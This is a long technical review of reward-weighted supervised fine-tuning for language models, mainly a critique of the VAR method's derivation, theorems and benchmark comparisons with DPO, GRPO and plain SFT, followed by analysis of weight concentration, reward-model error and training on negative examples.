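Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would make the weights depend on the reward again. Suppose that the prompt's own response has an average log-probability of −1 per token and the seven others −3. At β = 1, with the factor of π_ref included, the prompt's own response gets a weight of 0.51 if its reward equals that of the mismatched ones, and 0.89 if its reward is 2 points higher (own calculation). The higher reward thus raises the weight by a factor of 1.7, while the exact formula would raise it by a factor of 7.4. Averaging would be a usable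 heuristic for weighting data, but it would no longer give an estimate of Z(x), and the derivation does not show which policy it leads to.

Correcting the sampling probability does not help, because replies to other prompts give very little information about how well the model would answer this one. Suppose the reference policy wrote each response in the batch for its own prompt. The proper q(y_j) is then the average probability of y_j over the eight prompts, and nearly all of that average comes from the prompt y_j was written for. In the estimate for x_i, the prompt's own response contributes about exp(r(x_i, y_i)/β). The other responses are scaled down sharply. For example, if a short reply has a log-probability of −40 after its own prompt and −80 after x_i, the factor is about e⁻⁴⁰. The estimate again reduces to the term for the prompt's own response, so the weight exp(r/β)/Ẑ is about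 1 (own calculation).

Estimating Z well requires several responses to the same prompt. The average of exp(r/β) over samples from π_ref is an unbiased estimate, but it is still noisy with eight samples. In the toy example, its standard error would be 31% of Z at β = 1 and 54% at β = 0.5 (own calculation).

Du and colleagues compared the variance of the two approaches. The variance of the in-batch estimate fell sharply as B rose from 2 to 8, while the estimate from fresh samples was more variable and less consistent at small batch sizes. They take this as support for the in-batch method. But low variance does not show that an estimate is accurate, since an estimate that is always close to zero also has low variance. The fall with B may also be weak evidence, because if one response dominates and the estimate averages over the batch, going from 2 to 8 divides the same term by a number four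 times as large, which alone cuts the variance 16-fold (own calculation).

### Training responses that π_ref did not write

Even an exact Z(x) would not make VAR converge to π*, because the derivation requires responses from the reference policy and the experiments used fixed datasets. For the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, Du and colleagues trained VAR on about 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset built to counter common biases in reward models, such as a preference for longer responses. For the benchmark tests, they took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt written by several language models, and kept the response with the highest average score from GPT-4.

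Choosing the best of four responses already favours high rewards, and the weights then favour them again. In the toy example, if all four responses came from π_ref and the scores agreed with the rewards, the selected data would contain A, B and C in proportions of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. Plain SFT on those data would reach an average reward of 1.53, higher than the 1.35 of π* at β = 1. Adding exact exponential weights would shift the policy's probabilities further, to 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81, which is close to the optimal policy for β = 0.5 (own calculation).

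This is not necessarily a bad result, since a developer may well want a sharper policy, but β no longer has its usual meaning.

### What the boundedness theorem proves

Du and colleagues argue that VAR trains more stably than methods with negative weights because its loss has a lower bound. Their theorem states that if all weights are positive,

−E[w(x, y) log π_θ(y|x)] ≥ 0,

with equality only when the policy always gives the response with the largest weight.

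The inequality is correct. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and negating that and multiplying by a positive weight gives a number that can't be negative. Plain SFT has the same lower bound.

The theorem's condition for equality is wrong in general. In the toy example, C has the largest weight, but a policy that always gives C has an infinite loss, because A and B also have positive weights and log 0 is minus infinity. With exact weights at β = 1, the loss reaches its minimum of 1.00 at π* (own calculation). The minimum is also at π* in the same paper's proof of convergence, which contradicts the theorem's condition.

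The loss can equal its lower bound of zero when each prompt has only one response, as in VAR's training data. This happens when the model gives every training response a probability of 1, which means it has completely memorised the dataset and is as over-fitted as possible. The lower bound therefore doesn't prevent over-fitting, and the SFT models of Ouyang and colleagues over-fitted despite having the same bound.

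A lower bound on the loss is also little assurance of stable training. Each response's gradient is scaled by its weight, so one very large weight can ruin the model in a single step while the loss stays above zero. Limiting the weights gives better protection, and the softmax form of VAR's weight does this because no response can count for more than it would in plain SFT. If the experiments used that form, the limit would explain smooth training better than the theorem does.

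The February 2025 version also states a theorem that a single negative weight makes the loss unbounded below. The proof takes the probability of the negatively weighted response to zero and assumes that responses already at zero probability add nothing to the loss, but such a response adds infinity if its weight is positive. Keeping the other probabilities above zero fixes the proof, though the theorem still applies only to fixed weights, not to DPO.

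### The batch-size test

If the estimate of Z(x) mattered to the results, its quality should show when the number of responses behind it changes. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the UltraFeedback data with three micro-batch sizes. In a fourth run they estimated Z(x) from eight responses that π_ref had generated for each prompt. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH):

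| Estimate of Z(x) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch, B = 2 | 69.59 | 72.55 | 65.24 | 62.57 | 67.49 |
| In-batch, B = 4 | 69.09 | 75.44 | 68.29 | 60.32 | 68.28 |
| In-batch, B = 8 | 69.11 | 74.30 | 68.90 | 61.35 | 68.42 |
| Eight samples from π_ref | 67.83 | 75.97 | 65.85 | 63.66 | 68.32 |

Du and colleagues conclude that a larger batch helps slightly, but that the method is robust even at B = 2. They also find that in-batch estimation takes less compute than sampling and works a little better.

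Nearly all of the gain from B = 2 to B = 8 comes from HumanEval. Without it, the averages are 68.24 and 68.25. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain of 3.66 points amounts to six more problems solved, about one standard error for a single score. The in-batch run's advantage over the run with samples from π_ref also comes from HumanEval, where it solved five more problems. On the other three benchmarks, the run with samples from π_ref averaged 69.15, about 0.9 points higher (own calculation). The table has one result per setting and doesn't report the spread between seeds, so it isn't enough to rank the four estimates.

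The flat results could mean that two responses are enough for a good estimate. They could equally mean that each prompt's own response dominates the estimate, so adding more responses to the batch changes almost nothing. The run with samples from π_ref is more informative because its weights can follow the reward. Its average is within 0.1 points of the in-batch run's, so either the in-batch weights work about as well as properly estimated ones, or scores on these benchmarks barely depend on the weights.

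A run with every weight set to 1, which is plain SFT, would help separate these explanations. Du and colleagues mention training an SFT model on the same 10,000 selected responses, but they report benchmark results only for the untrained model, DPO, A-LoL and VAR. If plain SFT also scored about 68, the improvement would be due to the data selection and not the estimate of Z(x).

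## How does Variational Alignment with Re-weighting compare with DPO and online training?

VAR earned more reward than DPO in 19 of the 20 comparisons that Du and colleagues ran on conversations with an assistant. In a later test, it performed nearly as well as GRPO and took about a quarter as long per epoch. It is hard to tell how much VAR's weights contributed, because neither the main results nor the benchmark results include a model trained with plain SFT on the same responses.

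### Rewards on helpful and harmless conversations

The main experiment used four Llama models and six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and about 8,500 training examples from OffsetBias. Each method started once from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and once from a version that had already gone through SFT. The test set had about 8,200 conversations in four subsets, one that tries to provoke harmful answers and three that ask for help. A reward model called OffsetBiasRM supplied the rewards for VAR's weights and also scored the test responses. The table gives the mean score over the four subsets:

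| Model | Base model | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 25.88 | 45.66 | 57.44 | 62.98 | 65.84 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 30.33 | 58.42 | 61.51 | 69.00 | 68.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37.68 | 59.48 | 62.06 | 68.04 | 68.32 |
| Llama2-13B | 29.59 | 51.61 | 60.56 | 59.24 | 64.09 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 29.06 | 55.93 | 59.00 | 58.68 | 61.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.36 | 56.41 | 65.73 | 59.86 | 66.69 |
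| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.96 | 63.17 | 67.24 | 57.98 | 68.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.17 | 65.35 | 67.98 | 61.77 | 67.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.55 | 57.03 | 66.94 | 67.97 | 69.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4-bit | 37.27 | 34.02 | 48.73 | 30.61 | 52.45 |

VAR's average lead is 7.0 points when training starts from base models and 5.7 points when it starts after SFT (own calculation). Du and colleagues report an average gain over DPO of 7.16% in the abstract of the published version.

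Starting from a base model favours VAR, because the model has not yet learned to answer as an assistant. VAR teaches it to do so by having it imitate good answers, while DPO only raises the probability of good answers relative to bad ones. DPO normally follows SFT, so the last two columns are the fairer comparison. There, VAR leads by less than three points on three of the ten models, and DPO is slightly ahead on a fourth, Llama3.2-3B.

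Some of VAR's largest leads over DPO seem to come from DPO runs that went wrong. Both versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained at 4-bit precision to save memory, scored lower after DPO than the untrained model. Without that model, VAR's average lead after SFT falls from 5.7 to 3.9 points. On Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, running SFT first lowered DPO's final score by 5.2 and 3.6 points (own calculation), although SFT is supposed to prepare a model for DPO.

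Poor tuning is a likely reason for DPO's weaker results. Du and colleagues used the same learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.000005, for both methods and describe no search over β. DPO often needs smaller steps than SFT. For example, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) ran DPO at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best β differed by a factor of more than 30 between two tasks, so using a single untuned setting could easily lower its score by several points.

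The published standard errors are mostly below 0.5, but they aren't enough to show how reliable the gaps between the methods are. The paper reports standard errors even for the untrained models, so the three random seeds must vary how the test responses were sampled. It mentions no repeated training runs, and the scores from a second run of either method might differ by much more than these errors.

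Du and colleagues also overstate the Qwen results when they write that VAR beat DPO on every average, both on these conversations and on held-out OffsetBias prompts. On the OffsetBias prompts, DPO had the higher average with the 7B model when training started from the base model (65.81 against 65.38) and with the 14B model when it started after SFT (67.94 against 66.44).

### One reward model for training and testing

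VAR may have an unfair advantage because OffsetBiasRM provides both its training weights and the test scores. Training could exploit the reward model's mistakes, and those same mistakes would then raise VAR's test scores. DPO doesn't use OffsetBiasRM's scores in training, but it does train on the preference labels that OffsetBiasRM was trained on, so it shares some of the advantage.

How much VAR benefits depends on how closely its weights follow the reward, which is unclear from the printed formulas. If the weights hardly depend on the reward, VAR can't exploit the reward model much, but it is also little more than SFT.

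The reward model has a clear flaw in that it favors longer responses. On Llama3.1-8B after SFT, DPO's responses were about twice as long as the SFT model's, while VAR's stayed about the same length. In one example from Du and colleagues, the question was how to find out how much fuel a car holds. The VAR model's answer suggested the owner's manual or the manufacturer, in two sentences, and scored 31.69. The DPO model's answer digressed into national limits on storing gas and scored 60.75. The answer from DPO applied to the base model was a numbered list that repeated its own steps, and it scored 52.33.

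This bias works against VAR, which makes its higher averages more impressive. But a reward model that scores a rambling answer nearly twice as high as a correct short one is a poor measure of quality for either method.

The choice of training data is a further limitation. The test conversations come with a human-labelled training set, but Du and colleagues used OffsetBias instead because its rewards were more reliable. The reward models for the human-labelled set often scored the rejected response above the preferred one, which the researchers say seriously weakened their method.

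However, such disagreement is normal, as Ouyang and colleagues found, and any method that learns from human feedback has to handle it. A-LoL was trained on human-labelled conversations with this kind of disagreement, and handled it by discarding a third of the preferred responses. Nobody has shown how well VAR would perform on such conversations.

### Win rates and training curves

Using GPT-4o as a separate judge avoids the problem of the shared reward model. Du and colleagues sampled 99 prompts from each of the four subsets and asked GPT-4o to compare each model's answer with the response people had preferred. They showed it every pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first answer. VAR had higher win rates than DPO for most of the models in the main experiment, but the two were about level on Llama2-13B and VAR was slightly behind on Qwen2.5-14B.

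They also trained three "instruct" models, which had already been through RLHF:

| Starting model | DPO: win rate | VAR: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B, instruct | 29.2% | 61.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, instruct | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruct | 49.4% | 71.1% |

These are the strongest results in VAR's favour. If all three seeds used the same 396 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points (own calculation), well above the published 0.2 to 1.0. Chance could explain some of the 7-point lead on the 3B model but not the other two leads. On harmful requests, DPO's 3B model won 76.1% of comparisons and VAR's won 63.3%, which contradicts the paper's claim that VAR won on every subset.

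The table doesn't include the instruct models' win rate before this extra training. They may already have beaten the dataset's responses most of the time. If so, DPO damaged them and VAR left them roughly unchanged, which would be evidence that VAR is a safe method but not that it improves a model.

The GPT-4o and reward model evaluations also differed on whether VAR works better from the base model or after SFT. For the five Qwen models from 0.5B to 14B, VAR trained from the base model did better in the GPT-4o evaluation than VAR trained after SFT. The reward model evaluation gave the opposite result at four of the five sizes.

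During training on the 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models, VAR's reward on validation prompts rose gradually and levelled off, while DPO's fluctuated more and tended to fall from early on. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that VAR trains more stably. It did in these runs, but the curves don't show that its non-negative weights are the reason. Too high a learning rate could also have caused DPO's decline, and plain SFT, whose weights are all 1, might have been as smooth as VAR.

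### Knowledge, mathematics and code

For the benchmark tests, all the methods trained for two epochs on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. VAR and A-LoL used the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and DPO used the highest and the lowest. The table gives the results as percentages:

| Model and benchmark | Base model | DPO | A-LoL | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, MMLU | 37.46 | 32.45 | 35.78 | 38.57 |
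| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 1.90 | 4.55 | 4.09 | 6.67 |
| Llama2-7B, HumanEval | 3.05 | 7.32 | 12.80 | 14.02 |
| Llama2-7B, BBH | 12.77 | 39.10 | 38.16 | 37.56 |
| Llama2-7B, average | 13.79 | 20.86 | 22.71 | 24.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 67.13 | 68.64 | 68.62 | 69.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 86.13 | 74.53 | 64.97 | 74.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 64.63 | 33.54 | 54.88 | 68.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 29.30 | 53.06 | 61.14 | 61.35 |
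| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 61.80 | 57.44 | 62.40 | 68.42 |

VAR has the best average with both models, but on Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the score on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) from 86.13 to 74.30, or about 156 fewer correct answers out of 1,319. The overall average rose only because of the reasoning tasks in BBH. The average on the other three benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 70.8 (own calculation).

The BBH gain probably comes from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. All three methods raised BBH by between 24 and 32 points on both models, although they train in very different ways. BBH gives credit only for an exact match, so a base model that reasons correctly but doesn't state its answer in the expected form scores nothing. Almost any training on assistant-style answers could teach it that form.

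VAR's 11-point lead over DPO on Qwen2.5-7B also depends heavily on HumanEval, a programming benchmark that accounts for about four-fifths of it (own calculation). DPO's score there fell by nearly half, and such a large drop in one skill is another hint that the DPO run was badly tuned.

A-LoL is a closer comparison because it starts from the same responses as VAR. VAR's average was 1.5 points higher than A-LoL's on Llama2-7B and 6.0 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B. However, A-LoL discards some of the responses, so they differ in how much data they use as well as how they weight it.

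The 2026 version of the paper adds two tests of general conversation, with mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 8.73%, VAR 8.26% and the base model 4.01%. On Arena-Hard, VAR scored 10.8%, DPO 8.6% and the base model 8.4%. With 500 prompts, VAR's lead on Arena-Hard is little more than one standard error (own calculation), though Du and colleagues call it a clear win. DPO gained only 0.2 points over the base model on this benchmark, while Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned DPO run, with a different model and training data, gained about 16 points over SFT.

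### The comparison with GRPO

The first version of the paper had no online method in its experiments, although it claimed that VAR reaches the RLHF objective in a single SFT-like step. The later version compares VAR with GRPO on two models, using the same training data, test conversations and reward model as the main experiment:

| Model and method | Harmless | Helpful | All | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
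| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 61.75 | 70.38 | 68.23 | 174 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, VAR | 63.30 | 68.56 | 67.25 | 42 minutes |
| Llama3.2-3B, SFT then GRPO | 56.34 | 61.67 | 60.34 | 188 minutes |
| Llama3.2-3B, VAR | 57.97 | 62.69 | 61.51 | 37 minutes |

On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored one point higher than VAR. GRPO trains directly on the scores that the test uses, so the comparison should, if anything, favor GRPO, and a gap of one point is a good result for VAR.

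The Llama result is much less convincing. GRPO started from an SFT model and reached 60.34, but in the main experiment DPO reached 69.00 on the same model after SFT, and VAR reached 68.52. An online method that optimises the same reward model used to score the test should not finish almost nine points behind offline DPO, so the GRPO run probably failed to train properly. The comparison also uses different starting points, with GRPO trained after SFT and VAR trained from the base model.

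The same results contain a copying error. The row for the untrained Llama3.2-3B, with an average of 29.06, exactly repeats the figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B in the main experiment, where Llama3.2-3B averages 30.33. The error doesn't affect the gap between GRPO and VAR. The GRPO row probably belongs to a model of about 3 billion parameters, because its epoch took longer than the one on Qwen2.5-3B.

Du and colleagues claim in their abstract that VAR converges "over 5×" faster than GRPO. The measured ratio is 5.1 on Llama but 4.1 on Qwen (own calculation), and it compares time per epoch, not the time needed to reach a given reward. VAR's time also seems to leave out the scoring of responses before training, which covers about 68,000 combinations of prompt and response with micro-batches of eight (own calculation). VAR is still very likely to need less compute than GRPO, since it generates no text.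 It has no such advantage over DPO, which was slightly faster per epoch and used about the same memory (39 gigabytes per processor, against 38 for VAR).

### Would plain SFT have done as well?

Du and colleagues had SFT models available, since half of the main experiment starts from them. They report that the SFT model's responses were similar in length to VAR's, and they show its answer to the question about the fuel tank. That answer received a reward score of 31.36, against 31.69 for VAR after SFT. One answer proves very little, but the paper gives no other reward score for an SFT model.

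*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) shows why the missing comparison matters. It trained models of several sizes on mathematics under controlled conditions. With 1.5 billion parameters and three seeds per method, plain SFT scored 54.4% on GSM8K, ahead of KTO at 51.2%, DPO at 49.1% and SimPO at 38.7%. So, at least for small models, beating DPO doesn't show that a method's weights help. The order can change with size. With 7 billion parameters, DPO gained 8.0 points and SFT only 0.6.

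Plain SFT can also come close to online training with much less compute. In the same study's 1.5-billion-parameter runs, an online method called SGRPO gained 26.8 points using 2.8 GPU-hours. SFT gained 23.2 points using 0.23 GPU-hours, about a twelfth as much. VAR's result against GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B is consistent with this, so plain SFT might have produced a similar result.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* compares how different methods change a model's parameters. A reward-weighted method called RIFT moved them in nearly the same direction as plain SFT, and the two changes differed in size by at most 7%. The paper argues that if RIFT does better than SFT, the likely reason is that it takes larger steps in the same direction, so training SFT for longer or at a higher learning rate should close the gap. Online GRPO moved the parameters almost at right angles to SFT. These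 were reasoning tasks, where a reward may only mark an answer as right or wrong. In that case, weighting has much the same effect as discarding wrong answers, so graded rewards like VAR's could make more of a difference.

Weighting has brought modest gains in studies that included an SFT control. Baheti and colleagues gained 2.9 points of reward over SFT by multiplying the loss by the reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) tested another team's method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), on five mathematics benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, iw-SFT averaged 31.86, against 30.28 for plain SFT. With Llama-3.2-3B, it scored below plain SFT on one of the benchmarks, 5.13 against 8.65. The paper was promoting a rival method, so there was little incentive to tune iw-SFT carefully.

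VAR appears not to have been independently replicated or used as a baseline in any later paper. It isn't mentioned in the review of earlier work on weighted regression by He and colleagues, whose own method is also a form of weighted SFT. Du and colleagues themselves note "some inconsistent performance" in models trained with VAR but don't say which models or tasks were affected.

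## When does weighted fine-tuning over-fit or become unstable?

Non-negative weights give the loss a finite minimum, but the policy at that minimum may still do badly on new prompts, and training may not approach it smoothly. Reward weights can make both problems worse than in plain SFT, and a few simple formulas show by how much.

### A few responses can carry most of the weight

Responses with unequal weights give a less precise gradient than the same number with equal weights. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. In the toy example, it is 57% of the actual sample size at β = 1 and 30% at β = 0.5 (own calculation).

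If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective share has a simple form:

(E[exp(r/β)])² / E[exp(2r/β)] = exp(−s²/β²).

It shrinks very quickly as β falls (own calculation):

| s/β | Effective share | Out of 10,000 responses | Top responses that carry half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 | 31% |
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 | 2.3% |
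| 3 | 0.012% | 1.2 | 0.13% |

The effective sample size measured on real data may be too high because the sample lacks the rare, high-reward responses that should dominate the average. At s/β = 3, the formula depends mostly on rewards about six standard deviations above the mean, which a sample of 10,000 almost never contains.

When a few responses carry most of the weight, the policy learns their wording, length and mistakes along with whatever earned the reward. Training also becomes unstable. The best of 10,000 responses is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which gives it nearly 30 times the average weight at s/β = 1 and more than 1,000 times at s/β = 3 (own calculation). Optimisers usually limit the length of each step, but the response with the largest weight in the batch still controls the step's direction.

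Clipping the weights themselves helps more but changes the target policy. In the toy example at β = 1, a cap of 1.5 raises the effective share from 57% to 74% but lowers the probability of C after training from 0.53 to 0.39. For normally distributed rewards with s/β = 3, giving all rewards more than two standard deviations above the mean the same weight as a reward exactly two above raises the effective share from 0.012% to 9.5%. The target policy's average reward falls from 3 standard deviations above the mean to 1.8. Raising β to reach the same effective share would lower the average to 1.5, so clipping sacrifices less reward here for the same precision (own calculation). However, the clipped weights no longer distinguish very good responses from outstanding ones.

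Dividing the weights by the exact Z(x) stops one prompt from dominating the others, but it leaves the effective share within each prompt unchanged. Dividing by the average over a small group of responses also caps the weights, since no response in a group of eight can count more than eight times the average. This cap again shifts the target. If training normalises over pairs of responses from π_ref, the toy policy ends with a probability of 0.30 on C (own calculation).

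### Reward errors grow with the weights

Weighted fine-tuning gives high weights to responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation s, and both are normally distributed under π_ref. The average error under the optimal policy π* is then s²/β. With s = 0.5, the reward model overestimates the reward of π*'s responses by 0.25 on average at β = 1 and by 2.5 at β = 0.1 (own calculation).

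This amplification is a property of the RLHF optimum π*, so PPO would have it too if it reached π*. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer PPO to weighted SFT. A more accurate reward model would reduce the over-estimate. For example, averaging the scores of four reward models with independent errors would halve s and cut the over-estimate to a quarter of its size.

Errors of this kind don't make the policy worse, because the average true reward also rises, by the variance of the true reward divided by β. If the true rewards have four times the variance of the errors, 80% of the measured gain is real at every β (own calculation). Over-optimisation, in which the true reward falls, therefore requires a different kind of error, such as occasional large mistakes or a bias towards padded answers.

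In the toy example, one large error in the reward model is enough to make π* worse than the reference policy. If the reward model gives A a score of 3 instead of 0, π* at β = 1 produces A 81% of the time, and the true average reward drops to 0.31, below the reference policy's 0.70 (own calculation). Clipping also limits the effect of such an error, but it limits correct high scores in the same way.

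### With one response per prompt, the weights can stop mattering

Many datasets, including VAR's, have only one response per prompt. Memorising that response then minimises the loss for any positive weight, so a sufficiently flexible model ends up memorising bad responses as completely as good ones.

The weight then affects only how fast this happens. For example, two prompts might each have one response, weighted 0.358 and 2.645 like A and C in the toy example. Each response has its own logit and starts with a probability of 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 100 steps the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.96, but after 1,000 steps they are 0.97 and 0.996 (own calculation). A weight of exactly zero removes a response from training for good, so discarding poor responses, as A-LoL does, can have a lasting effect where a small positive weight would not.

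When a prompt has several responses, the weights determine what the model converges to, because raising the probability of one response leaves less for the others. With only one response per prompt, the weights affect the result only if training stops early or if the prompts share parameters, so that fitting one response makes another harder to fit.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights on image classifiers faded during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weighting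 but different random seeds agreed on 78%, so changing the weights altered the predictions no more than changing the seed did. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

Earlier theory for linear models had suggested this outcome. Once a classifier separates its training examples perfectly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters. In the long run, the boundary between the classes depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this effect formally for deep networks using the kinds of solution that gradient descent favours. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect generalisation,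 both through the margin between the classes and by bringing the training data closer to the target distribution.

Some forms of regularisation preserve part of the weights' effect. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters did so, as did batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They point out that the weights' influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, and the derivation of the weights doesn't show how strong the penalty should be.

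Language models are usually fine-tuned for a few passes, not 1,000, so the example weights probably still have some effect when training stops. Responses to different prompts also often share openings or phrases, which a model can't memorise separately for each prompt. But the experiments are still a reason not to train longer to get more out of the weights, because longer training increases over-fitting and reduces the difference the weights make.

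### What training without negative examples gives up

Reward-weighted SFT can ignore a bad response but can't directly lower its probability. This limitation has no effect at first if the responses are sampled from the current model and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that wrong responses then contribute nothing to the gradient of either SFT on the correct responses or REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and that the two gradients are the same apart from a factor equal to the share of correct responses.

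The two differ once the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the data. Le Roux and colleagues show what happens if training subtracts a baseline c from every reward but makes no correction for the old data. The loss becomes

constant + R⁺ KL(μ⁺‖π_θ) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻‖π_θ) − c KL(μ‖π_θ).

μ is the policy that generated the responses, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are its good and bad responses, weighted by the size of their rewards. R⁺ and R⁻ are the total sizes of those rewards. The first KL term pulls the policy being trained towards the good responses, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. The baseline term pulls the policy towards μ if c is negative and pushes it away if c is positive.

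If rewards are 1 and −1, subtracting a baseline of −1 gives every bad response a weight of zero, so the model trains only on good responses. The loss then has a lower bound and training is stable, but the policy stays closer to the old one. Without the baseline, the loss has no lower bound, because it keeps falling as the probability of a bad response approaches zero. The same is true of any loss with fixed negative weights.

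*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives an example of the information lost when failures are discarded. A player chooses between two levers. The left one succeeds half the time and the right one always does. If the reference policy pulls each equally often, the successes include twice as many right pulls as left ones. A model fine-tuned on the successes therefore pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and succeeds in 83% of attempts, while the best policy would always pull the right lever. The first step of a mathematical solution can be like the left lever, leading to a correct answer only some of the time.

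Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), proposed by Le Roux and colleagues, also trains on the failures. It keeps the full weight on good responses and multiplies the negative weight on bad ones by π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1, so the push against a bad response weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce it. With rewards of 1 and −1, TOPR would pull the left lever 22% of the time and succeed in 89% of attempts. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 from the rewards would reduce left pulls to 7% and raise the success rate to 96% (own calculation).

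The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and two sets of about 7,500 mathematics problems each, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH. The model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each MATH problem, then trained on them for one pass without a KL penalty. REINFORCE without a correction improved at first but then collapsed, and most of its solutions no longer gave an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most responses soon moved outside the range in which it learns from them.

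Training with TOPR on the good responses alone was stable, but accuracy ended up substantially lower than when training on all the responses. The gain from bad responses came mainly from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy. When used to train a model to check solutions, TOPR raised the checker's accuracy from 33% to 71% and cut its share of unreadable verdicts from 34% to less than 1%.

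About a third of the responses in the default dataset were bad, so discarding them also shortened training by a third, which could explain part of the difference. A second experiment is more informative because it kept the number of responses at 50,000 and changed only the balance between good and bad ones, through the baseline. If a share p of the responses is good, the effective share is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)].

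Accuracy was highest when the effective share of good responses in the data was 10–20%, and it fell markedly when that share exceeded 50%. This held whether the actual share was 10% or 50%.

The usual baseline, the dataset's average reward of 2p − 1, gives an effective share outside this range. Subtracting it always produces a share of exactly 50% (own calculation). Le Roux and colleagues likewise conclude that the expected reward is not always the best baseline. When a policy is trained on old data, the baseline determines both how noisy the gradient is and how far the policy can move from the data.

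In the default setting, removing the upper limit on the ratio did not reduce accuracy, although the gradients kept growing. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the share of bad responses to 60% and relaxed the separate limit on gradient size a hundredfold. Under these conditions, TOPR still improved on the starting model, but the version without the upper limit made it worse, and the share of what they call "bad reasonings" rose from 12% to 31%.

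All these tasks have answers that a program can check. In ordinary conversation, training relies on a reward model's scores to identify bad responses. If a good answer mistakenly got a low score, training that penalizes low-scoring responses would suppress it, while positive-only training would just fail to learn from it.

### Tightening the bound between SFT and reward

Other methods compute their weights from the model's own probabilities. They start from the fact that SFT on successful responses maximises a lower bound on expected reward. This bound replaces the ratio u = π_θ/π_ref with 1 + log u, so it loosens as the policy moves away from the reference.

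Qin and Springenberg tighten it by inserting a third distribution q:

E_{y∼π_θ}[R(x, y)] ≥ E_{y∼π_ref}[(q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) R(x, y) (1 + log (π_θ(y|x)/q(y|x)))].

This bound is exact when π_θ = q. Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) uses a slightly older copy of the policy as q, so the bound changes with the policy during training. iw-SFT weights each successful response by q/π_ref. If the copy were always up to date, the gradient would be the same as in R-LoL with a reward of 0 or 1.

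In the two-lever example, iw-SFT learns to pull the right lever every time, even though its training data contains no failures. This is possible because it also uses the reference policy's probabilities, which are equal for the two levers. If each round trains the policy until it matches the weighted data, and q is then set to the new policy, the odds of right against left go from 2:1 to 4:1, then 8:1, and so on (own calculation). This procedure is repeated reward-weighted regression on a fixed dataset.

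The same compounding can amplify chance imbalances in the dataset. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under π_ref, but the dataset happens to contain 52 copies of one and 48 of the other. SFT would learn that 52:48 split, while iw-SFT would shift it to 69:31 after ten rounds and 98:2 after fifty (own calculation). A tighter bound brings training closer to maximising reward on this particular dataset, including such imbalances, and the bound has no penalty for distance from the reference policy.

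The weights also become more uneven. If the logarithm of q/π_ref is normally distributed across responses with standard deviation t, the effective share of the sample is exp(−t²). If tokens are independent and each contributes a standard deviation of 0.1, then t = 2 for a 400-token response, and the effective share is 1.8% (own calculation). Qin and Springenberg acknowledge this trade-off between a tight bound and stable weights, and clip or smooth the weights to control it.

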